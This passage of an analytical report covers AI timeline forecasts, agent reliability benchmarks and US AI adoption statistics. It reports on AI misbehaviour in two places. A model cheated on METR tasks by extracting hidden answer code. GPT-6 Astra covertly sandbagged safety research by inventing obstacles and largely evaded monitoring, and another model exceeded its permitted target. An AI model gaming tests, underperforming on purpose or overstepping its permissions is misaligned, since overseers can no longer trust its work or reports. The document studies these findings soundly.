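|---|---|---|
| Research taste | Extends the recent pace of AI progress until AI has the taste SAR requires | July or September 2027 |
| Task automation | Extends Anthropic's graph of how far AI has automated its R&D tasks | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Extends staff's own estimates of their uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
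| Uplift per ECI point | Extends the growth in how much each point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Filtered model | Keeps runs of the AI Futures Model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research-taste method gives a date in 2027 by assuming only that the recent pace continues, with no further speedup from the loop. But that pace comes largely from well-specified tasks, which provide little evidence about taste. Extending the task-automation graph has a different weakness, because the last tasks to be automated, which limit the speedup, may be much harder than the earlier ones.

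The forecasters also used a toy model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year if a software-only explosion occurs. The model assumes that the loop speeds up, so it can't be evidence that the loop will do so.

The AI Futures Model produces thousands of possible futures from different values of its uncertain inputs. Lifland and colleagues filtered these runs, keeping only those in which AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. The median arrival date for SAR in those runs was February 2027, and in the typical one, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. When they also required AI's contribution to have been only 1.2x in May, the median SAR date moved later, because the remaining runs grew more slowly.

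This procedure treats an uncertain estimate as if it were a measurement. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the model originally gave less than a 4% probability to an acceleration of at least 1.7x. If METR were, say, five times as likely to report its result when the acceleration really was that large, Bayes' rule would raise 4% to only 17%, whereas filtering raises it to 100%. The correct figure could be well above 17%, since METR's result is also a reason to doubt the model that produced the 4%. The February 2027 result is best read as what the model implies if METR is right.

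Most of the methods give 2027, but they are not independent. Anthropic supplied the task-automation graph, the staff estimates and most of the data behind METR's report, so an unusual year at one company would distort them all. The same small group also chose how to extend each trend and where SAR lies on it. If the errors of six forecasts have a correlation of 0.8, averaging them is only as accurate as averaging 1.2 independent ones.

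The same problem had arisen in August, when Kokotajlo was struck that he got nearly the same answer from three ways of forecasting AC, based on time horizons, uplift and revenue. He had guessed the inputs to all three. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that they might have unconsciously favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing some of his inputs.

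Their shared assumptions could also make the dates too late. Most of the simple methods leave out any further speedup from automation, so if their inputs are right and that speedup occurs, SAR would come earlier than they suggest.

### What each outcome would look like in the data

A single doubling of pace does not show that progress is compounding. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score had already almost doubled in April 2024, probably because of reasoning models.

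Todd listed four possible explanations for the speedup in AI progress in early 2026: a fluke, an unusually large increase in training compute, the arrival of general skills that help with long tasks, or a feedback loop. After a fluke or a one-time increase in compute, progress should return to its old rate. General skills should raise scores on long tasks more than on other tests. Only a feedback loop should make research keep getting faster.

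| Measurement | If the speedup compounds | If bottlenecks dominate |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of progress relative to the old trend | Keeps rising, for example from 2x to 3x and then 5x | Levels off or falls back |
| Time for the extra speed from AI to double | Gets shorter | Gets longer |
| Progress when R&D compute grows at its usual rate | Keeps accelerating | Slows unless compute grows faster |
| Tasks left to people | Shrink towards nothing | Settle into a small set that takes most of the time |
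| Gap between the leading company and its rivals | Widens | Stays about the same or closes |

A steady pace of 2x would be harder to interpret. If Cotra is right that uplift has to keep growing just to hold a faster pace, a constant 2x could mean that AI is improving quickly but only just keeping up with harder problems.

Pretraining loss could help with the first measurement. It measures how poorly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI published its loss trend in November and Kaplan published Anthropic's in December. Loss avoids a major weakness of AECI, its dependence on how hard particular benchmarks are. But it doesn't measure anything models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which produces much of their skill at coding and research.

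The gap between companies already provides some evidence. Tadepalli argues that if better internal models were the main source of progress, Google DeepMind should have fallen further behind OpenAI and Anthropic during 2026. Instead, its latest Gemini models nearly closed the gap in public results. This favours bottlenecks only modestly, because public models don't show how far ahead the companies' unreleased ones are. Google may also have made up for weaker internal AI with more chips. In that case, computing power could still offset a lead in automated research, as people who expect compute to be the bottleneck would predict.

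## How reliable are AI agents in real work?

A research speedup can keep growing only if people hand over more of the work to AI agents. How much they can hand over depends on how often the agents fail and whether anyone notices. In 2026, agents under human supervision rewrote programs of more than half a million lines. Yet the best agent tested on paid freelance projects produced acceptable work only about one time in six. An average success rate can't explain both results, because it doesn't show whether an agent fails in the same places each time or how easily people can catch the failures.

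### Four parts of reliability

Suppose two agents each complete 80% of their tasks. One fails the same 20% every time, so its users learn to do those tasks themselves. The other has a 20% chance of failing any given task, so its users have to check everything.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure such differences. The group, which includes Narayanan, took its ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which failures are dangerous. It divides reliability into four parts:

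- **Consistency:** the agent gets the same result when it repeats a task.
- **Robustness:** it keeps working when a tool fails, a data format changes or a user words the request differently.
- **Predictability:** its stated confidence matches its success rate and is lower when it has failed.
- **Safety:** when it does fail, the harm is limited.

The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of 165 tasks required web browsing and file handling, and another set of 26 simulated customer service for an airline. Each agent attempted each task five times. They then reworded the instructions, deliberately made tools fail, and asked the agents to report their confidence in their results.

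Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, with moderate gains in customer service and almost none on the more open-ended tasks. Recent models estimated their chances of success better and broke fewer rules, though they still sometimes charged or refunded the wrong amount. Most models handled tool failures well, but many were more sensitive to harmless changes in wording. On the open-ended tasks, newer models were no better than older ones at telling their successes from their failures.

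The consistency result needs careful reading. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues calculate

consistency = (2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails five times out of five. Four successes give 0.36. If a better model raises the number of successes on a hard task from zero to three, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. Flat consistency can therefore accompany progress that is valuable to people who check the results. It is a worse sign for anyone who wants to leave an agent unattended.

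The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are also older than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

### How errors add up

If an agent succeeds at each step of a task with probability p, and any failed step ruins the result, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ, assuming the steps fail independently.

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
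| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An agent that makes one-tenth as many errors per step can complete tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success. Noticing and repairing nine out of ten errors has the same effect. If an agent gets 1% of steps wrong, these repairs leave only 0.1% wrong and raise its chance of completing a 100-step task from 37% to 90%.

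Someone can also check the finished result and ask the agent to try again. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of five independent attempts. A researcher who can recognise a good result needs only one success, and the chance of getting at least one is 99.97%. But if a company uses the agent to serve five customers, all five attempts need to succeed, and the chance of that is only 33%.

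Trying again doesn't help when an agent always fails for the same reason. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. Even with unlimited attempts and a perfect checker, its success rate would have risen only to about two thirds.

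### The gap between 50% and 80% time horizons

METR's time horizons also suggest that some tasks are much harder for AI than others of the same length. If an agent had the same chance of failing in each minute of every task, its 80% horizon would be 0.32 times its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5), but the measured ratios are lower.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
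| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, first estimate | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, after METR corrected its method | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, also adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | 0.17 |

The figures for o3 and GPT-5, which tdo collected, come from METR's older task set, so the comparison across models is rough.

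The first estimate for Opus 4.6 exaggerated the gap between its 50% and 80% horizons. METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, but its analysis of the remaining uncertainty shows that the method still widens the gap. METR's method assumes that a model almost never fails very short tasks. When a model does fail a few, the whole curve flattens, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR tested this by replacing Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

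Mistaken estimates of task length have a similar effect. METR's adjustment for them, which it considers very uncertain, gives the ratio of 0.17 in the last row. That is still well below 0.32, so real differences in difficulty probably explain much of the remaining gap.

None of this reaches the reliability that dangerous work requires. Extending the corrected curve for Opus 4.6 to 99% success gives a horizon of about 20 seconds, which probably reflects the curve's shape more than the model's ability. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

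The newest models are harder to compare. Todd put the best 80% horizon at 3.1 hours in May 2026, but METR considered 50% horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its task set at the time. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how the evaluation treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A model that cheats on tasks it could have solved honestly may be capable, but its users can't treat a passed test as proof of good work.

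### Paid projects and professional tasks

The Remote Labor Index tests whether agents can complete freelance projects that clients had commissioned. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, data analysis and game development. They total more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Scale AI, which developed the test with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the median project took a person about 11.5 hours and cost $200.

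An agent receives the client's brief and files and has to deliver the finished work. Human evaluators compare this with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the AI's work at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the scores as of mid-2026:

| Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
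| Best agent when the test began | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best score rose about sixfold in roughly eight months. Part of this rise may be due to the setup, which was also better for the last three models. They could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised each piece of work until it accepted it or the budget ran out. The Center for AI Safety found this criticism useful because the first agent usually overrated its own work.

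AI critics have limits too. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom that should have been rendered from its 3D model, which was malformed. A critic would have to open the 3D file to catch this, and current agents do that poorly. An AI judge that the Center for AI Safety had calibrated on earlier models gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, more than twice their real scores, though it ranked the models in roughly the right order. An automated judge can therefore help track progress but greatly overstate how much work is good enough to sell.

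Agents did no worse on projects that had taken people longer. They failed at some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would have taken a person hours. A time horizon measured on software tasks therefore can't predict which freelance projects AI will complete.

OpenAI's GDPval uses experts to grade AI's work on professional tasks from many occupations. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and a third test. They expected AI systems with higher scores to be more useful, but warned that a high score doesn't mean AI can do a whole job, because the tasks are so well defined and self-contained. GDPval also has an automated grader, which agrees with the experts about five percentage points less often than they agree with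 one another.

GDPval's choice of fields also matters. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) criticise broad tests for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because many ordinary tasks don't justify the price of the best models. Their own test has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and AI self-improvement. That selection is more relevant to the dispute over AI research, while a test that chooses fields by economic share is better suited to questions about wider adoption.

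Epoch AI tested AI on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October 2026 the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned an average of 65% of the available marks (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). An agent at that level may save a colleague time, but someone still has to find and supply what it missed.

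Weaknesses in AI agents' work may be getting harder to find. Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he observes that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. A reviewer can look up a false citation quickly, but needs expertise and time to notice a poor judgement in otherwise expert work.

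### Large projects that succeeded

Agents have completed software projects far larger than any in these tests. Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes moving Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines that runs JavaScript code, from one programming language to another. One engineer supervising Claude finished the work in 11 days.

GitHub rebuilt the software that runs its Copilot coding agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines of code. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer did most of the work using AI, with support from a team. He estimated that the AI cost about $120,000 and that the project would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

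Agents can achieve these results even if they make many mistakes. If an agent had a 99.9% chance of writing each of Bun's 535,000 lines correctly, about 535 lines would be wrong. The project could succeed only if the engineer, the agent or automatic tests found and repaired the errors that mattered. This is unusually easy in a rewrite, because the old program shows how the new one should behave. It is harder for a freelance animator, who has no earlier version of the video to test each scene against.

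Much of the coding in an AI lab can be specified and checked in the same way, so the rewrites are good evidence that supervised agents can automate a large part of that work. They are weaker evidence about unattended agents, because an experienced engineer set the goal and decided when the result was good enough.

### When a model does worse on purpose

These calculations all assume that failures are accidental. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks with different stated purposes. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when the purpose was to make AI more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no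 gap.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, which included tasks such as teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many such cases. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour.

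An ordinary capability test would miss it too. On its own, the 10% score on the safety tasks would have looked like a lack of skill, and the 16% score on the other tasks would not have revealed a problem. OpenAI could see the gap only by comparing nearly identical tasks. Checks that work well against random errors may also fail here, because a model that gives a plausible but false reason for stopping can mislead the person deciding whether to try again.

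Reliability can improve in one respect and worsen in another. OpenAI also tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Judged by this test alone, the newer model would seem more trustworthy.

### Why hospitals need more reliability than laboratories

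The reliability an agent needs depends on how serious a failure would be and how easily someone can detect it. Suppose a successful AI-run experiment saves a researcher eight hours, while a failed one takes two hours to recognise and discard. Delegating these experiments saves time on average if more than 20% of them succeed.

Suppose an AI tool saves a doctor ten minutes per patient, but an unnoticed serious error does as much damage as losing 1,000 hours of the doctor's time. The tool is worthwhile only if such errors affect fewer than one patient in 6,000. If the doctor spends five of the ten saved minutes checking the tool's work and catches 90% of the serious errors, the tool is worthwhile if it makes them for fewer than one patient in 1,200.

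The hospital would have to observe about 18,000 patients without a serious error to be 95% confident that such errors affect fewer than one patient in 6,000. A new model could make different mistakes, so the hospital might have to repeat much of the test after each upgrade. Some industries have stricter standards. Rabanser and colleagues note that US aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

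This could delay AI in hospitals even after it had become reliable enough. But in a laboratory, developers can rerun an experiment, compare it with earlier results and discard it if it fails. Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between assistants and unattended systems. An agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful when a person reviews its work and unacceptable when nobody does. They point to coding assistants, which spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers could review the output before using it.

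AI research also includes work that is hard to check. An experiment can run correctly and still lead to a false conclusion, especially if the agent doesn't repeat it to rule out chance. Safety research is particularly hard to judge from the outside, so covert underperformance is a greater risk there than in making code run faster. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought, with some uncertainty, that the model was unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

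### What each view predicts

Some reliability results would do little to show which camp is right. In Asterisk, both camps expected AI to become reliable enough to be useful wherever a person could reasonably check the work. The rewrites of Bun and Copilot's software therefore fit both views, although their size and speed may somewhat favour short timelines. Occasional absurd failures are weak evidence for the diffusion-limited view, since both camps thought such failures might well continue until 2029.

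The camps disagree more about how fast reliability will improve when nobody is checking.

| Measurement | Short-timelines view | Diffusion-limited view |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | Grows about as fast as the 50% horizon | Falls further behind |
| Results on repeated and reworded tasks | Become steady within a few years | Stay uneven while average scores rise |
| Remote Labor Index | Continues to rise quickly | Levels off as the remaining failures prove harder to fix |
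| Human attention that a large project needs | Shrinks with each generation of models | Stays high, especially where results are hard to check |

METR has found that time horizons at 50% and 80% reliability grow at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels of reliability. If so, with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the tenfold gap between the corrected horizons for Opus 4.6 is a delay of about a year, which favours the short-timelines view. Rabanser and colleagues' results favour the diffusion-limited view, because two years of rapid gains in ability brought little extra consistency. Both findings can be right if agents are learning to do longer tasks but remain erratic on tasks near the limit of their ability.

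Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 ratings from experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They found that AI was improving gradually across many tasks at once, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. This makes it less likely that AI needs a single breakthrough in reliability before it can do most jobs, though gradual improvement can still be fast.

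The Remote Labor Index is a clearer test. The share of projects completed acceptably by the best agent rose from about 2.5% to 16% in eight months. If the odds of success kept rising at that rate, the best agent would complete half the projects by early 2027. Part of the rise came from a better setup, so some slowdown would be unsurprising under either view. But if the best score were still below 30% at the end of 2027 despite much better coding models, reliability in checkable work would clearly not be carrying over to other professions. AI companies might still have automated most of their research by then, because they can choose work whose results they know how to check.

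## How fast is AI being adopted?

Unlike most other organisations, AI companies can pick work that suits their tools. Estimates of AI adoption in the US range from about 5% to 78%, mainly because they measure different things.

| What people measure | What it counts | Latest US figure |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% (November 2025) |
| Any use by firms | Businesses that used AI in the past two weeks | 25.0% (November 2026) |
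| Any use by workers | Employed adults who use generative AI for their job | 40.5% (August 2026) |
| Working time | Share of all work hours spent using generative AI | 5.3% (August 2026) |
| Reorganised work | Firms that have redesigned jobs and procedures around AI | No comparable figure |

The diffusion-limited view depends most on how fast firms reorganise their work, which is the hardest to measure.

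### Access and use

According to the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of senior executives, 78% of the labour force works at firms that use AI, and 54% at firms that use large language models. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) treats the 78% as an upper bound on access to AI tools at work, since many employees of these firms may never use them. The figure leaves out free chatbots, which anyone with a phone can open.

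Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses, and roughly 20,000 reply. Since November 2025 it has asked whether each business used AI in the previous two weeks "in any of its business functions". The share answering yes rose from 17.3% that month to 25.0% in the two weeks ending 1 November 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

Earlier figures from the same survey are much lower because the Bureau used to ask only about AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) notes that use under this narrower definition rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The new wording then raised the measured rate to about 18%, so joining the two series would make adoption appear to nearly double within weeks.

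In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again to comply with an executive order, and it now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI". Willison (2026) wondered in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* whether the new name would affect the answers. The national figure barely changed, from 24.6% just before the new wording to 24.2% just after.

Large firms use AI more than small ones. Willison averaged the six surveys to early October and found that 40.7% of businesses with at least 250 employees used AI, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four. The larger group makes up 0.9% of US firms but employs 56% of workers, so the adoption rate is higher when firms are weighted by employment. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted this way.

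Allen thinks that differences in samples and weighting explain much of the gap between the Census Bureau's 18% and the Atlanta survey's 78%. But if weighting by employment raises the Census figure only to 32%, most of the gap must have other causes. Allen also suggests that executives may know about more uses of AI than the people who answer the Census survey, count trivial uses, or feel pressure to present their company as efficient.

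Ramp, which handles spending for businesses, uses payment records instead of survey answers to track how many of the firms in its data pay for AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share at more than half in September 2026. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the Bureau's old question confused people and left out uses in finance, sales and customer service. The Bureau's figure jumped after the question was reworded, which supports this argument, but at 18% it was still far below the 46.6% that Ramp reported. Firms that use Ramp are not a random sample of businesses, and its records miss free tools and AI built into other software.

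Use is more common among workers. The Real-Time Population Survey is a national online survey of adults aged 18 to 64. The share of employed respondents who answered yes to "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" rose from 33.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, which presents the same survey, gives 40.5% for August 2026. The survey has averaged more than 4,000 respondents per wave, so a drop of almost five points is larger than chance would usually produce, but it could reflect a change in who took part.

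Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Meanwhile, the share of workers using it for their jobs slipped from 43% early in the year to 41%. How fast adoption appears to be growing therefore depends on the measure. Both results can be right if existing users began using AI more often, perhaps mostly outside work.

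Survey estimates of how often people use AI at work also differ. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) cites a study by Gallup and two partners in which 28% of employees used AI at least weekly. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 39.2% had used it for work in the previous week.

### Working time

Generative AI assisted 4.1% of US work hours in late 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. In the August survey, the share was 5.3%. Workers in that survey estimated that AI saved them 2.1% of all work hours, or about 24 minutes for each hour they spent using it. Those savings are self-reported, and software developers have badly misjudged their own time savings.

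Executives don't seem to use AI much more than other people do. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. 69% of their firms used AI, but the executives averaged 1.5 hours a week using it, or about 4% of a 40-hour week.

In 2025, LEAP's median expert forecast that generative AI would assist 18% of US work hours in 2030, while the median member of the public forecast 10%. If the share keeps growing at its average rate from late 2024 to spring 2026, about 33% a year, it will reach 23% by the end of 2030. Using the August figure instead lowers the growth rate to about 16% a year and the projection to 10%. Because a single survey can move the projection from above the experts' forecast to the public's, it is too early to call either forecast wrong.

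Working time may also become a less useful measure as agents improve. If an engineer spends 20 minutes instructing an agent that then works all night, she might report only 20 minutes of AI use. Data on how much text and code firms pay AI to process would capture the overnight work, but Allen notes that this research is at an early stage.

### Has work been reorganised?

The best evidence on the speed of AI adoption is indirect. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) links workers' use of AI to their occupations and tasks, and describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In 80% of occupations and for 40% of job tasks, at least one in five workers uses generative AI, but in most of these cases fewer than half do.

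They also found that AI use varies widely among people who do very similar work. If employers had generally redesigned jobs around AI, people in the same job would probably use it at more similar rates. This suggests that individuals are deciding for themselves whether to use AI, although the variation could also arise if a few employers had reorganised thoroughly and the rest hadn't.

In a Gallup survey, frequent AI users reported spending less time writing and searching for information. But *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that most noticed no change in how much they collaborated. Redesigning a workplace normally changes who works with whom, as it did in electrified factories.

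Another kind of evidence comes from AI companies' own records. The Anthropic Economic Index, for example, sorts conversations with Claude by the work tasks they resemble. Its percentages are shares of one company's usage, so they don't measure what share of workers or work hours involve AI. Bick and colleagues warn that measures based on chat records tend to assign conversations to generic activities that many occupations share. If a lawyer and a nurse both ask for help with an email, their conversations may be assigned to the same activity, even if AI has changed one job far more than the other.

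### Faster than the personal computer?

Generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time personal computers took, according to Harvard University. ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which implies that personal computers took about a decade to reach that share.

Equipment probably explains much of the difference. Employers had to buy a computer for each worker, and electrification required power stations, wiring and motors. Most office workers already have what they need to use a chatbot and can usually switch to a better model without installing anything. Access and first use should therefore spread much faster than they did for electricity. But the nearly 40-year delay in electrified factories was mostly a delay in reorganising work, and easy access to AI doesn't remove the need for that.

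A firm that wants AI to handle insurance claims still has to decide which claims a person should check, who is liable for a wrongful refusal, and how new staff will learn to judge claims without processing them. Better AI could help design the new procedure, but it cannot by itself settle who pays when the procedure goes wrong.

Some barriers to adoption can fall quickly, however. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* notes that hardly anyone was using ChatGPT's reasoning models almost a year after their release. Use of reasoning rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the appropriate model automatically. OpenAI also sends engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere adapt its models to their work.

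Narayanan and Kapoor contrast such learning with changes that require many organisations to act together. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are obvious. This distinction is more useful than a general comparison with electricity. AI companies have the means and a strong incentive to make their products easier to use, so barriers to learning may last only a few years. They have much less power over professional licensing, court procedure or hospital liability, where delays could last decades.

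So far, firms' own predictions give little sign of a sudden surge. TechInformed, citing a US Bureau of Economic Analysis working paper, reports that in late 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly more than 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 20–23% expected to be using it six months later. Actual use had reached 25% by November, slightly more than firms had expected.

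### What revenue adds

Revenue is better evidence of adoption than survey responses, because a firm that keeps paying for AI presumably finds it useful. Todd considers revenue the hardest measure of AI progress to game. He calculated that the leading AI companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold. AI may be worth even more to buyers than they pay, because competition from free models holds prices down.

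In August 2026 the AI Futures Project used revenue as one of its three ways to forecast AC. The forecasters found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue had risen tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, which gives

future revenue = current revenue × 10^(ECI gain / 15)

A gain of 5 points would therefore multiply revenue by about 2.2. The forecasters project the ECI forward, calculate the revenue at each level and guess how much a company would be earning when it reached AC. They estimate that the ECI rises 15 points a year, so the formula implies that revenue grows tenfold each year. However, they expect growth to slow, and use a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year.

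They acknowledge that revenue also depends on how many chips a company reserves for customers and on its profit margins, and that the relationship may not stay exponential. The level of revenue when an automated coder arrives is also a guess. A company with an automated coder might keep it for its own research, and its revenue would then rise later than its capabilities.

The formula also can't hold for long unless adoption speeds up enormously. The largest AI company's annualised revenue was about $65 billion in 2026. Two more years of tenfold growth would take it to $6.5 trillion, more than the annual output of any country except the US and China. Anyone who uses the formula that far ahead is assuming the rapid economic change that the diffusion-limited view disputes.

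OpenAI's revenue has recently grown much more slowly than the formula predicts. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that revenue was about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier. The ECI would normally rise 2.5 points in two months, which corresponds to 47% revenue growth under the formula.

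Two flat months at one company are weak evidence about demand for AI as a whole. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as a year earlier (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). Customers may also be moving to a rival. In Ramp's data, the share of businesses paying OpenAI has levelled off since late 2025, and more businesses now pay Anthropic than any other provider Ramp tracks.

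The company earning $65 billion was presumably Anthropic, since OpenAI's third-quarter revenue amounts to only $40 billion a year. But Anthropic counts sales through partners, such as cloud companies, in full. If a customer pays a partner $100 and the partner keeps $20, Anthropic records $100, while a company that leaves out the partner's share records $80. In September many outlets reported $70 billion for OpenAI, but Axios (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explained that someone had adjusted this figure upward to match Anthropic's method. Measured the same way, the two companies may have had similar revenue.

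Revenue can also overstate what buyers would spend if prices covered all of a company's costs. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Some of the spending behind that loss presumably went to research instead of serving customers, so the loss doesn't show that each sale loses money. Firms may also be paying for trials they will later abandon. Revenue is better evidence of adoption when the same customers renew and expand their use over several years.

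### Why capital spending is not adoption

The largest technology companies are spending far more than AI companies earn. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) lists planned 2026 capital spending of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's 2026 report on the four companies' spending.

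Companies order chips and buildings before they know how much customers will use them, so this spending reflects what executives and investors expect rather than how much AI is being used. Many of the chips go to training and experiments, which would continue for a while even if few new customers appeared. Investors have seen the same benchmarks and revenue figures as everyone else, so their optimism is not separate evidence.

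Capital spending affects how fast AI research can go because it pays for R&D compute. Slow adoption could delay research automation mainly by limiting this spending. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. They can't do that indefinitely without much higher revenue or lenders willing to wait for repayment.

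### Which adoption results would matter

More people trying chatbots would be very weak evidence against the diffusion-limited view, because people can try them without their employers changing anything. Even LEAP's 18% of work hours would be compatible with decades of adjustment if workers spent most of those hours drafting and searching within existing jobs.

| Possible result | Bearing on the diffusion-limited view | Bearing on how soon AI automates research |
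|---|---|---|
| AI assists 18% of work hours in 2030 | Little | Little |
| AI assists 40% of work hours by the end of 2028 | Counts against it, especially if use is deep in most occupations | Slightly favours short timelines |
| By 2029, most large hospitals, insurers and law firms have redesigned jobs and let AI act without case-by-case review | Counts strongly against it | Slightly favours short timelines, since it suggests reliable AI |
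| Census figure stays near 25% for two years | Favours it | Almost none |
| Falling revenue leads companies to cancel data centres | Favours it | Counts against short timelines by limiting R&D compute |

The strongest evidence against the diffusion-limited view would be cautious industries reorganising their work around AI within a few years, because firms would have had to deal with procedure, training and liability in that time. To observe this, researchers would have to survey employers about which tasks they had removed from people's jobs, which decisions AI made alone and who was responsible for its errors. Surveying the same firms each year would show how long reorganisation takes.

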